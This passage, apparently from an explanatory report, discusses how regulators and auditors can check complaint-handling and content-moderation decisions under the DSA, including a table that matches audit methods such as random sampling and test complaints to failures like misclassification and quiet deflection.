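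The check also needs a target that the platform set in advance, but the DSA neither requires one nor defines "accuracy". A platform could count every decision that nobody overturned as accurate, so its reported accuracy would rise if it granted fewer complaints.

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing platforms' reports with the public database, and the database with the platforms' underlying data. The first comparison can reveal contradictions, but the platform supplies both sets of figures. The second could reveal missing or false entries. The DSA lets regulators and approved researchers request the underlying data, but researchers have complained of unclear forms, strict eligibility rules and slow replies.

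An ombudsman or auditor could check a complaint filter properly if the law let them draw their own random sample from all the complaints the organisation had closed. Without that power, they see only complaints from the few people who persist. The organisation must also act on what the checks find. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly chose 5% to 10% of its draft decisions for a quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how many cases the courts later sent back.

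### Matching the checks to the failures

| Method | Misclassification | Quiet deflection | Selective escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of rejections | Measures it | Misses it | Shows which groups lose out |
| Test complaints | Find expected kinds | Find obstacles, but not how many people give up | Find it through paired letters |
| Random bypass | Measures it | Misses it | Shows what officers would otherwise see |
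| Calls to people who dropped out | Find a few cases | Estimate it roughly | Mostly miss it |
| Random sample of original decisions | Finds some cases | Finds some people who never complained | Shows who got a review |
| Bounds from reversals | Give a minimum for wrong decisions | Miss it | Miss it |

The table omits full records and outside access because they support all of these checks. An agency with a limited budget would probably learn most from a blind review of randomly selected rejections and a small sample of original decisions.

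None of the methods fully catches quiet deflection. If Joan hangs up after 40 minutes on hold, the agency may have only a record of an abandoned call, with no name or reason. A sample of stopped payments could include her case, but investigators would still have to reach her, and a letter to her address on file would go to flat 3B.
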